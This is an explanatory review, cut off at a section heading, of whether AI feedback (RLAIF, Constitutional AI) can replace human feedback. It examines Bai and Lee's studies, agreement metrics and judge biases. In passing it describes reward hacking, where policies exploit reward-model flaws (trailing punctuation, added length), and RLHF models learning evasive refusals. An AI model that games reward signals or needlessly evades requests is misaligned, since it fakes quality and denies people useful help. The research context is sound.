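# Can AI feedback replace human feedback in training language models?

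## How does AI feedback work, and what exactly is claimed for it?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains language models using an AI model, instead of a person, to judge which of two answers to a prompt is better. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make conversational systems such as ChatGPT successful. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced RLAIF as one part of a procedure for making an assistant less harmful. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), from Google, compared the two methods directly. These two studies are the main evidence for the comparability thesis, the claim that training on AI judgements gives results about as good as training on human ones.

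### Training on human preferences

A pretrained language model continues text by predicting the next word, which it has learned to do from a very large body of writing. That alone does not make it a good assistant. In RLHF, developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, which it learns to reproduce token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces the SFT baseline, the model against which researchers usually measure later gains.

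Example answers can teach a model only so much. The quality of a summary, for instance, depends on the whole text, and nobody has a formula for it that a training algorithm could optimise directly. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. RLHF typically needs at least tens of thousands of these labels, according to Bai and colleagues.

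People cannot sit beside the training run and rate every answer the model tries, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their labels. It takes a prompt x and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, averaged over all the labelled pairs, as small as possible:

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Applied to the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, it gives the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice. If the two answers score the same, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if the rejected answer leads by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training raises the preferred answer's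 score relative to the rejected answer's, with the largest adjustments when the reward model has the order wrong. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lee and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE, one of the simpler algorithms for this. A separate network estimates the expected score, and training makes answers more likely if they score above that estimate and less likely if they score below it. Each answer receives a single reward, once it is complete.

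The weak point is the reward model, an approximation fitted to the sort of answers that the starting model tended to write. A policy trained to maximise its score without restraint will drift towards text where the approximation fails, so the score rises while the answers get no better, or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this problem but does not eliminate it. In Lee and colleagues' objective, the policy maximises (1 − β) times the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the SFT baseline. They set β to 0.05. Their policies, whether trained with human or AI feedback, still often ended summaries with superfluous full stops or spaces, possibly because of reward hacking. The researchers removed these before showing the summaries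 to human evaluators.

### Replacing the labeller

RLAIF changes one step of this pipeline by having an AI judge, instead of a person, mark the better answer. The reward model and the policy then learn from these labels in the same way. The obvious attraction is the price, which Lee and colleagues estimate at less than a tenth that of human annotation.

Replacing human raters with a model also changes what a label records. A human label reflects a particular worker's preference, guided by rating instructions the worker may have read closely or loosely, while an AI label reflects how a model applied a written instruction to two texts. Whoever writes that instruction gains some of the influence that thousands of individual judgements used to have, and Bai and colleagues built their method around this fact. They call their list of written principles a constitution because, they argue, any developer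 of a general AI system has to choose some principles to govern it, even if these stay hidden.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

The procedure starts from an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the rest from examples. A helpful-only assistant tends to comply. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.

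The researchers then appended a fixed request asking the model to identify ways its reply was harmful, unethical or illegal. In the wifi case, the model wrote that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy and may be against the law. They followed this with a matching request for a revision, and the model's new reply advised against the plan. A principle consists of a critique request and its revision request. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them close variants of one another, and drew one at random for each round.

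The researchers read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that many of its critiques were inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. With large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well, but the researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

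Next they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in answers sampled from the helpful-only assistant on 135,296 human-written prompts. This fine-tuning moves the model's typical answers towards the desired kind in advance, so that reinforcement learning requires less exploration.

This is the first stage to use AI preference labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. The judge, typically a pretrained language model, received a few worked examples of the task, then the conversation, a principle, and the two responses as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Each comparison again used one of 16 principles, drawn at random, which made the resulting reward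 model more robust than using a single principle did.

The researchers used the probabilities that the judge assigned to A and to B as a soft label, which reflected how close the call was. Soft labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the judge's pick. When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, it usually settled on one option in its reasoning, and the probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1. Policies trained on such confident labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers forced the probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 percent.

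AI supplied only the harmlessness labels. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied roughly 43 percent of its labels. Human labels had also helped train the helpful-only assistant that wrote the first replies, the critiques and the revisions. Bai and colleagues describe the reward model as a hybrid. The result is therefore evidence about replacing human feedback on harmlessness in a system that still relied on human feedback for helpfulness.

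### Lee and colleagues' procedure

To compare human and AI feedback more cleanly, Lee and colleagues took existing datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers, and had an AI judge relabel the pairs. The datasets covered summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they could then train one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model with no special training as a judge, and the policy was the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

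The judge's prompt opens with an introduction to the task. In one version this is just the question of which response is better, and in another it resembles the detailed instructions given to human annotators. The prompt may then include worked examples, followed by the text, the two candidate responses and a closing cue such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities that the judge would continue with "1" or "2" and rescaled them to sum to one.

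Language models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To offset this, the researchers ran every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. If the judging model gives summary A a probability of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.55. This near-tie is fair because the model's preference changed with the order.

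The researchers can also have the judge write out its reasoning, which takes two passes. They first ask it to explain which candidate is better, considering coherence, accuracy and coverage if the candidates are summaries. They then add its explanation to the prompt and measure the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before.

Soft labels call for a slightly more general loss. Write p for the judge's probability that answer 1 is better and d for the reward model's score for answer 1 minus its score for answer 2. The loss becomes

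−[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d)].

When p = 1, this is the RLHF formula. When p = 0.55, the loss is smallest when σ(d) is also 0.55, which means a score gap of only 0.2. The reward model therefore learns which response the judge preferred and how strongly. Lee and colleagues note that this amounts to distilling one model's judgement into another.

They also tested a variant that does without the reward model, called direct RLAIF or d-RLAIF. Its rationale is that a reward model goes stale. It has learned from answers that the policy wrote, or might have written, at the outset, and as training changes the policy, the new answers look less and less like those. In d-RLAIF the judge scores each answer during training instead. The prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10, and the researchers take the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each:

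s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10.

If the judge divides its probability evenly between 7 and 8, the answer scores 7.5. The researchers then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. The judge must run on every answer the policy tries, whereas the standard method uses it only to build the dataset. To limit the computation, the researchers used the small PaLM 2 model as the judge. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. This variant uses no pairs and therefore no preference labels, so it bears only indirectly on whether AI labels can replace human ones, although it belongs to the same family of methods.

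### Three meanings of "comparable"

The claim that AI feedback is comparable to human feedback may be about the labels, meaning that an AI judge picks the same answers as people do. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge's pick matches the human label. Lee and colleagues make this claim outright, reporting that on summaries their judge agreed with people about as often as human annotators agree with one another. Bai and colleagues are more cautious. They tested models on 438 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written, and concluded that AI judgements were "becoming competitive" with reward models trained on human labels. They compared accuracy with another model's on questions that the laboratory had set, which is quite different from measuring agreement with a crowd of ordinary raters.

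A different claim, the comparability thesis proper, is that people judge the answers of a policy trained on AI feedback to be as good as those of one trained on human feedback. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which human evaluators prefer one policy's answer to another's, with 50% as a tie. This is the main claim of Lee and colleagues, who found the two kinds of policy level on two tasks and the AI-trained one ahead on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues also say that their method equalled or exceeded human feedback on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues rightly object that this earlier study never compared the two kinds of feedback directly. Its AI-trained policy had also gone through critique and revision, and the policy trained on human labels had not, so the study compared two whole training methods.

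The rate at which AI labels match human labels is not enough to tell whether the two would train equally good policies. A judge might differ from people on many close calls and still push a policy in the right direction on average. It might also match people on nine comparisons in ten but make a consistent error on the rest, which reinforcement learning would then exploit.

The most ambitious claim is that AI feedback can replace human feedback on work that people cannot judge. Neither study tests this. Bai and colleagues give it as a motive, but say the supervisor's abilities must keep pace with those of the system it supervises, and its goals must stay aligned with what people intend. Lee and colleagues do not make the claim, and for medicine, law and employment they would keep carefully trained human experts as the gold standard. Agreement rates and win rates, the measures in use, could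 not test the claim because both use human judgement as the correct answer, which is unavailable for work that people cannot judge.

### Human and AI feedback at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a written constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the current version, a long document that gives reasons and replaces the old list of standalone principles. According to the announcement, Claude itself uses this document to produce training data, including sample conversations, responses that fit the stated values and "rankings of possible responses". Rankings of responses are preference labels, so AI feedback in the 2022 sense remains in use. In the announcement, Anthropic does not state what share of the labels comes from people or report any test comparing human and AI labels.

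The change of form matters to anyone who wants to know what standards an AI judge applies. Bai and colleagues had recommended a short list partly because outsiders can read it and see what the training aims at. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally prefers cultivated judgement to strict rules, and concedes that this sacrifices some predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation. The concession is about Claude's conduct in general, but it presumably also applies when Claude ranks answers.

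People remain involved at several points. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the text, along with earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, which could equally mean human or AI labels. The system card for the same model has a section on crowd workers. Askell and colleagues also give human oversight priority over Claude's own ethical judgement for now. They argue that training is far from perfect, so a model could end up with harmful values or mistaken views that people would need to find and correct.

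Anthropic says it will disclose in its system cards where a model's behaviour departs from the constitution. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, covers the same two failings that concerned Bai and colleagues, harmful answers and needless refusals. The model rarely refused benign requests. On single questions, it gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly when the request concerned illegal substances.

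## Did the original studies show that AI and human feedback perform equally well?

Lee and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that AI and human feedback perform about equally well. It supports that claim for summaries and dialogue but doesn't prove they are equal. Bai and colleagues' earlier result on harmlessness is weak evidence about the labels themselves.

### Bai and colleagues' harmlessness result

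Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn, two models replied and the worker picked one of the replies. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models of various sizes and stages of training. They converted the picks into Elo scores, where only the differences between models matter. By the usual convention, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of comparisons.

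Among the 52-billion-parameter models, those trained by Constitutional AI scored higher on harmlessness than the RLHF models, including the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The comparison looks well controlled at first sight, because every reinforcement learning run used the same set of prompts and used human labels for helpfulness.

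The problem is how the evaluators judged harmlessness. In Anthropic's earlier work, researchers asked workers to choose the more harmless reply. A canned "I can't answer that" is harmless, so the labels probably favoured evasive answers, and the RLHF model learned to give them. For the new tests, the researchers told evaluators that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objection. The evaluators were therefore marking the RLHF model down for evasiveness it had learned from its training labels.

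This probably affected the results. The RLHF model's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of its training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness. They also fine-tuned a language model to predict how harmful a worker would rate a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4. By this measure, the same RLHF model's responses to 64 hostile prompts became steadily less harmful during training, as did those of the constitutional models. The researchers warn that these scores may be poorly calibrated because workers may use the scale differently. Still, the contrast between the two measures suggests that the evaluators were penalising evasion more than harm.

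The RLHF models also began reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, whereas the models trained with AI feedback had first gone through critique and revision. Most of the earlier labels came from workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while workers at Surge AI did the new evaluations. A fair test of the labels would have needed new human labels, collected under the new instruction, and the same starting model for both methods. Bai and colleagues did show that a developer needs no human labels for harmlessness to train a harmless assistant that rarely evades questions.

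### Lee and colleagues' direct test

Lee and colleagues kept many more conditions the same. Humans and AI labeled the same pairs of answers, and all the policies started from the same small model. For summaries and helpful dialogue, evaluators ranked several policies' answers to the same prompt, without ties. For harmless dialogue, they rated each answer separately as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and a ranking would have meant little.

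The study used about 2,000 rating instances in total, each with one prompt and several answers. Three people ranked the answers in each instance, and their rankings agreed reasonably well. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.6 and 0.7. The table gives the main results, where RLAIF and RLHF refer to the policies trained on AI labels and human labels.

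| Task and measure | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF wins over SFT baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF wins over SFT baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF wins over RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF wins over SFT baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF wins over SFT baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF wins over RLHF | 52% | 50% |
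| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: harmless answers, SFT baseline | 64% | 64% |

People often prefer longer answers, so Lee and colleagues corrected for length. The policy trained on AI feedback wrote summaries averaging 164 characters, compared with 161 for the policy trained on human feedback and 132 for the baseline. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the evaluator's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the preference between answers of equal length. On summaries, this removed more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline but barely changed the comparison between human and AI feedback. The correction depends on the accuracy of the regression, and the researchers note that training the policies to write answers of similar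 length would be a sounder method.

Two smaller problems remain. For summaries, the reward model for human labels started from the pretrained PaLM 2 Extra-Small, while the one for AI labels started from the SFT baseline. Lee and colleagues had tried both starting points and chosen whichever worked better for each kind of label, but the choice changed accuracy by only about a point. The more serious problem is that they used a language model to help choose the final version of every policy, by having it judge how often a candidate's answers beat the baseline's. They also read a dozen examples themselves. The human-trained policy therefore received a little AI feedback too, and the procedure may have favoured candidates that AI judges rate highly. Neither problem seems large enough to have hidden a wide gap between the two kinds of feedback.

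The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences, but dropped it because neither kind of feedback meaningfully improved on the baseline after they corrected for length. This was reasonable, since we would learn nothing from a tie between two methods that both fail, but it means the evidence comes from tasks on which preference training was already known to work.

The AI-trained policy's 12-point lead on harmlessness was statistically significant. Although the human labels again came from Anthropic's earlier work, the problem that undermined Bai and colleagues' comparison does not explain this lead, because Lee and colleagues' evaluators only had to decide whether an answer was harmful. A canned refusal would therefore have helped the human-trained policy. But the measure does not account for usefulness, and a policy that refused every request would score 100%. One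 possible reason for the lead is that the AI judge was asked which response was more harmful, which is close to what the evaluators later had to decide. The human labels, by contrast, came from workers who were also trying to provoke the model into saying something harmful as they labeled.

### Does a tie prove equality?

Lee and colleagues' main claim in their conference presentation is that RLAIF performs "on par with RLHF" on all three tasks. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they base this on finding no statistically significant difference. Such a result means only that the data would not be surprising if the two policies were equally good. The policies may be equal, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a gap.

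The roughly 2,000 instances covered three tasks and several side experiments. If 500 of them compared human and AI feedback on summaries, and each is counted once, the 95% confidence interval around the 50% result would run from about 46% to 54%. Around the length-corrected estimate of 47%, it would run from about 43% to 51%, or wider, because the correction adds uncertainty. On these assumptions, the data rule out a large advantage for human feedback but not a modest one. To demonstrate equivalence, researchers would choose in advance the largest gap they consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within it.

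An average can also hide differences that cancel out. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the human-trained policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, where the AI-trained policy did not. The AI-trained policy was sometimes less fluent and wrote run-on sentences. A blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

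The experiment compared AI feedback with only one set of human labels, so the quality of those labels matters too. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who collected the labels for summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their workers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. But they usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. When they took the majority choice of three workers, agreement with the researchers' own judgement rose from 72% to 77%. A developer willing to pay for three labels per comparison might therefore have trained a better policy than the one that tied with AI feedback.

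### The 78% agreement figure

Lee and colleagues base their claim about the labels themselves on two agreement rates for summaries. Labels from their best prompt matched the human choice 78% of the time. The human agreement rate, which they took from Stiennon and colleagues, was 73–77%.

The two figures describe different sets of pairs. Lee and colleagues measured the judge's agreement only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, at either end of a nine-point scale. Stiennon and colleagues included all levels of confidence and left out only comparisons on which somebody expressed indifference. All of their pairs came from a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, which made many of the choices difficult. Workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

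Agreement depends heavily on the difficulty of the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues report rates from about 65% for the least proficient workers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best workers on the easiest. To get high-confidence labels, they set each worker's cut-off so that the labels above it should match the researchers' choices 80% of the time on average. That 80% is a better comparison for the judge's 78%, though still a rough one, because Lee and colleagues used the same fixed cut-off for every worker. On this reading, the judge came close to human agreement on fairly easy pairs, but the figures do not show that it matched or exceeded people.

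Lee and colleagues tested how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people had preferred, using human labels that neither model had trained on. The models trained on human labels were more accurate than those trained on AI labels on every task: 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmless dialogue. Yet the resulting policies tied on summaries and helpful dialogue, and the AI-trained policy did better on harmless dialogue.

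In the same study, the researchers also trained two policies on AI labels for summaries, changing only the judge's prompt. A detailed prompt that asked for written reasoning raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. But the reward model trained on these better labels was less accurate at predicting held-out human choices (74.2% versus 77.9%), so choosing the prompt by that accuracy would have produced the worse policy.

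Part of the explanation may be that the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on those labels can learn the workers' particular habits and gain accuracy from them. Different people evaluated the final policies, and they had no reason to reward those habits. Training also exploits consistent mistakes more than random ones. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview of training methods, repeats a common description of human feedback as noisy but little biased and AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. Lee and colleagues conclude that the only real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people judge the answers.

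### Smaller judges, mixed labels and cost

Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge to see whether AI feedback needs a judge larger than the policy. Its labels matched human choices only 62.7% of the time, but evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline in 68% of comparisons. The policy trained with the large judge had won 71%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). After correction for length, both win rates were 59%. A drop of 15 percentage points in the judge's agreement with humans had little visible effect on the policy, which is another reason to distrust agreement as a measure of how useful labels are.

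Direct RLAIF, in which the judge scores each answer during training, did even better. With the small judge, its summaries won 74% of comparisons with the baseline, or 65% after correction for length. Evaluators also preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from the policy trained on the small judge's preference labels. For helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were the same model checkpoint, the trained policy beat the baseline 66% of the time, so a model can improve by grading its own answers. These results show that AI feedback can work without a larger judge, but the researchers did not compare these policies side by side with human-trained ones, so it is unclear whether AI feedback would still match human feedback in that case.

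Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit when Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization on both. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, and neither policy had a significant advantage in a direct comparison. This was one simple way of mixing the labels. The researchers suggest that a developer could instead train on AI feedback first and then refine the policy with human feedback, or collect far more AI labels than human ones.

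Lee and colleagues had added AI labels to pairs that people had already judged, but later work has combined the two kinds of feedback more selectively. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels all the data, and a reward model trained on those labels helps to find the ones most likely to be wrong. People then correct these, and the cycle repeats. The paper reports that this method matches the quality of fully human-labelled data with a fraction of the human work.

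If AI labels are only as good as human ones, the case for using them depends heavily on price. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on OpenAI's GPT-4 prices, assuming a prompt of 830 tokens and 61 tokens of written reasoning, run twice with the order of the answers swapped. For the human figure, they assumed that a worker reads 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. At these rates, labeling the 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human workers. These estimates use 2023 prices and exclude the cost of training annotators, hiring experts or setting up the AI judge.

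### Was a stronger model doing the work?

Another criticism concerns why AI feedback improves models. In early 2024, many open models learned first from example answers written by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels supplied by the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the labels helped mainly by making up for weak examples.

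They tested this on about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, using open models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. In the AI-feedback version, a model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions and then from GPT-4's preferences on the rest. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on labelled pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. In the other version, the model learned to imitate GPT-4's own answers to all the instructions.

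AI feedback usually raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over training on GPT-3.5's answers. But training on GPT-4's answers worked as well as AI feedback or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the labels, AI feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

This was surprising because the AI model that supplied the preference labels also judged the final answers, using the same prompt, which should have favoured AI feedback. Sharma and colleagues illustrate one likely explanation with a toy problem in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers of known quality. The stronger model's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the weaker model's around the 40th. Comparing pairs of its own answers teaches the weaker model to choose the better ones, but it rarely produces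 an excellent answer that training could reinforce, whereas imitating the stronger model gives it better answers from the start.

To check whether the finding depended on DPO, Sharma and colleagues also trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With PPO, AI feedback added at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and about 20 for imitating GPT-4. They had little computing power for this test and suspect that it understates what PPO can do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, supports that suspicion, reporting that carefully tuned PPO can outperform DPO on harder preference data.

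In their critique, Sharma and colleagues examined whether developers should use a strong model to judge answers or to write them. They used no human labels or evaluators, so their study cannot show whether AI labels are worse than human ones. They also warn against extending their finding to human feedback. People find it easier to compare good answers than to write them, while a language model can often write an answer for less than it costs to compare two.

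Lee and colleagues' gains over the baseline may have another explanation. Their baseline for summaries was trained on summaries written by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to those human-written ones in 79% of comparisons. Perhaps training the small model on PaLM 2 Large's summaries would have helped just as much. That would not affect the tie between human and AI labels, since both policies started from the same baseline. Learning from a stronger model also can't explain the gain in helpful dialogue when a checkpoint graded its own answers, because no stronger model took part in that training.

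The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but recent overviews still rely on Lee and colleagues for the comparison, with varying confidence in the result. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites the study as "validating AI feedback as a substitute", while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says only that it can be competitive in some settings, which is closer to what the experiment supports. The GRAPE overview also reports some evidence that basic RLAIF made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct, a drawback that a harmless rate would not measure. It says Li and colleagues developed a hybrid of human and AI feedback in 2024 after those findings.

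## How closely do AI judges match people, and what biases do they pass on?

How well an AI judge agrees with people depends on which people supplied the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, following the same instructions. Narayanan had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model score the same summaries. Averaged over the four qualities, its scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

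The crowdworkers do not seem to have been careless, which would have explained this. A typical crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they were responding consistently to something. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the AI judge did. When the judge was a Qwen model, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, which was 64 times its size, but the correlation with the crowd never rose above about 0.05. The experts' ratings varied with which of 16 systems had written the summary, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied somewhat with the source article and not with the system. Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts did have the advantage of seeing one another's scores before rating a second time.

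This crowd would have told a developer nothing about which of the 16 systems wrote better summaries, so an AI judge that matched it perfectly would have been useless for this. Such a complete split isn't inevitable, since the workers whom Stiennon and colleagues trained usually agreed with the researchers. But saying that AI labels are as good as human ones means little without specifying which humans did the labeling.

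### How pooling human ratings flatters the judge

When several people rate the same item, researchers often pool their ratings into a single label, usually the mean or median, and measure how well the AI judge agrees with it. They then compare this with how well individual people agree with one another. The comparison favors the judge, because pooling cancels some of the raters' individual errors and makes the label easier to agree with than a single person's rating.

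Suppose six people rate a set of answers, and each rating is the answer's true quality plus a personal error that varies as much as quality does. Any two people's ratings will have a correlation of 0.50. An AI judge exactly as accurate as one of them will have a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of all six, so comparing the two figures will make the judge look more accurate than a person.

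He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, found this effect in three software engineering benchmarks, covering code summaries, the messages programmers attach to changes, and code readability. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On readability, the model Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the pooled ratings of nine people, who scored only 0.23 among themselves. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the other eight, the human score rose to 0.40. With this matched baseline, the best AI judge from each original study scored below the human level on all three benchmarks, though the gap on readability was small enough to be due to chance.

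Matching the baseline still left at least one apparent AI advantage. On code summaries to which all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement was 0.41 to 0.45, while the human raters' stayed near zero. But He and colleagues had selected these summaries because the three people disagreed, which forces down the human figure but not GPT-4-turbo's, since its scores played no part in the selection.

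To see how much this mattered, the researchers put a person in the judge's place. They used the disagreement between two raters to identify contested summaries, then scored the third rater against those two. The third rater beat the human baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two raters, beat it by 0.26 and 0.30. A human rater can therefore look superhuman on contested items just because that rater's scores weren't used to select them.

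The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges. Even when all three people gave a code summary the same content score, these models' agreement with it was between 0.52 and 0.68. The pooling problem largely does not affect the 78% agreement on summaries that Lee and colleagues reported, because most of their comparisons had only one human label.

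### Judging research proposals

People find some work much harder to judge than a summary. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked whether AI models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first their preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They agreed on 68% of the revised judgements in which they reported strong confidence.

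Recordings of the discussions help explain the low initial agreement. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which rereading can correct. In 23%, the two had different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In these last two kinds of disagreement, no judge, human or AI, could agree with both researchers.

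For the benchmark, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. The team estimates that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on 19 out of 20 tests of this length, so even the best result is hard to tell from luck. All the other models scored within that range. The researchers had the advantage of talking to a colleague first, while each model judged alone.

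### Why the kind of error matters

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still have very different effects on a model trained with their labels. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs, and two judges each disagree with them on 25 pairs. Judge A's mistakes are random, so they roughly cancel out and it picks the longer answer about 50 times. Judge B makes mistakes only by choosing the longer answer, so it picks the longer answer 75 times.

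Suppose a developer trains a reward model on thousands of labels like these. Judge A prefers the better answer 75% of the time, whatever its length. The reward model's loss is smallest when it scores the better answer 1.1 points higher, since σ(1.1) is 0.75. Judge A's random mistakes make this gap smaller than it should be, but the better answer still gets the higher score.

Judge B's labels are always right when the better answer is longer. When the better answer is shorter, they are right only half the time, so the reward model learns to score it the same as the longer, worse answer. A policy trained on these scores can raise its score by adding words. More labels from judge A would make the reward model more accurate, but more labels from judge B would only reinforce the mistake.

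Baig and colleagues found models making the same kind of error as judge B. Researchers and models judged proposals that each answered a question about AI safety. Both were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this too much weight. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

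### Position bias

Lee and colleagues ran each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often a judge chose the same position both times, which meant choosing a different answer each time. Their largest judge did this on 18% of pairs and their smallest on 56%.

Position bias may do little harm in training, despite these figures. A reward model scores each answer separately, with no information about which one the judge read first. If the order is random, the bias has the same effect as judge A's random mistakes. Its effect becomes systematic only if the order is related to the answers, for example if a developer always lists one model's answers first.

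Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes the bias towards one position but does not make the judge better at telling the answers apart. In the TASTE experiments, swapping two proposals changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to be the least accurate, even after the researchers averaged over both orders. Both teams measured position bias in the judging but did not trace its effect on a trained policy.

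### Favouring related models

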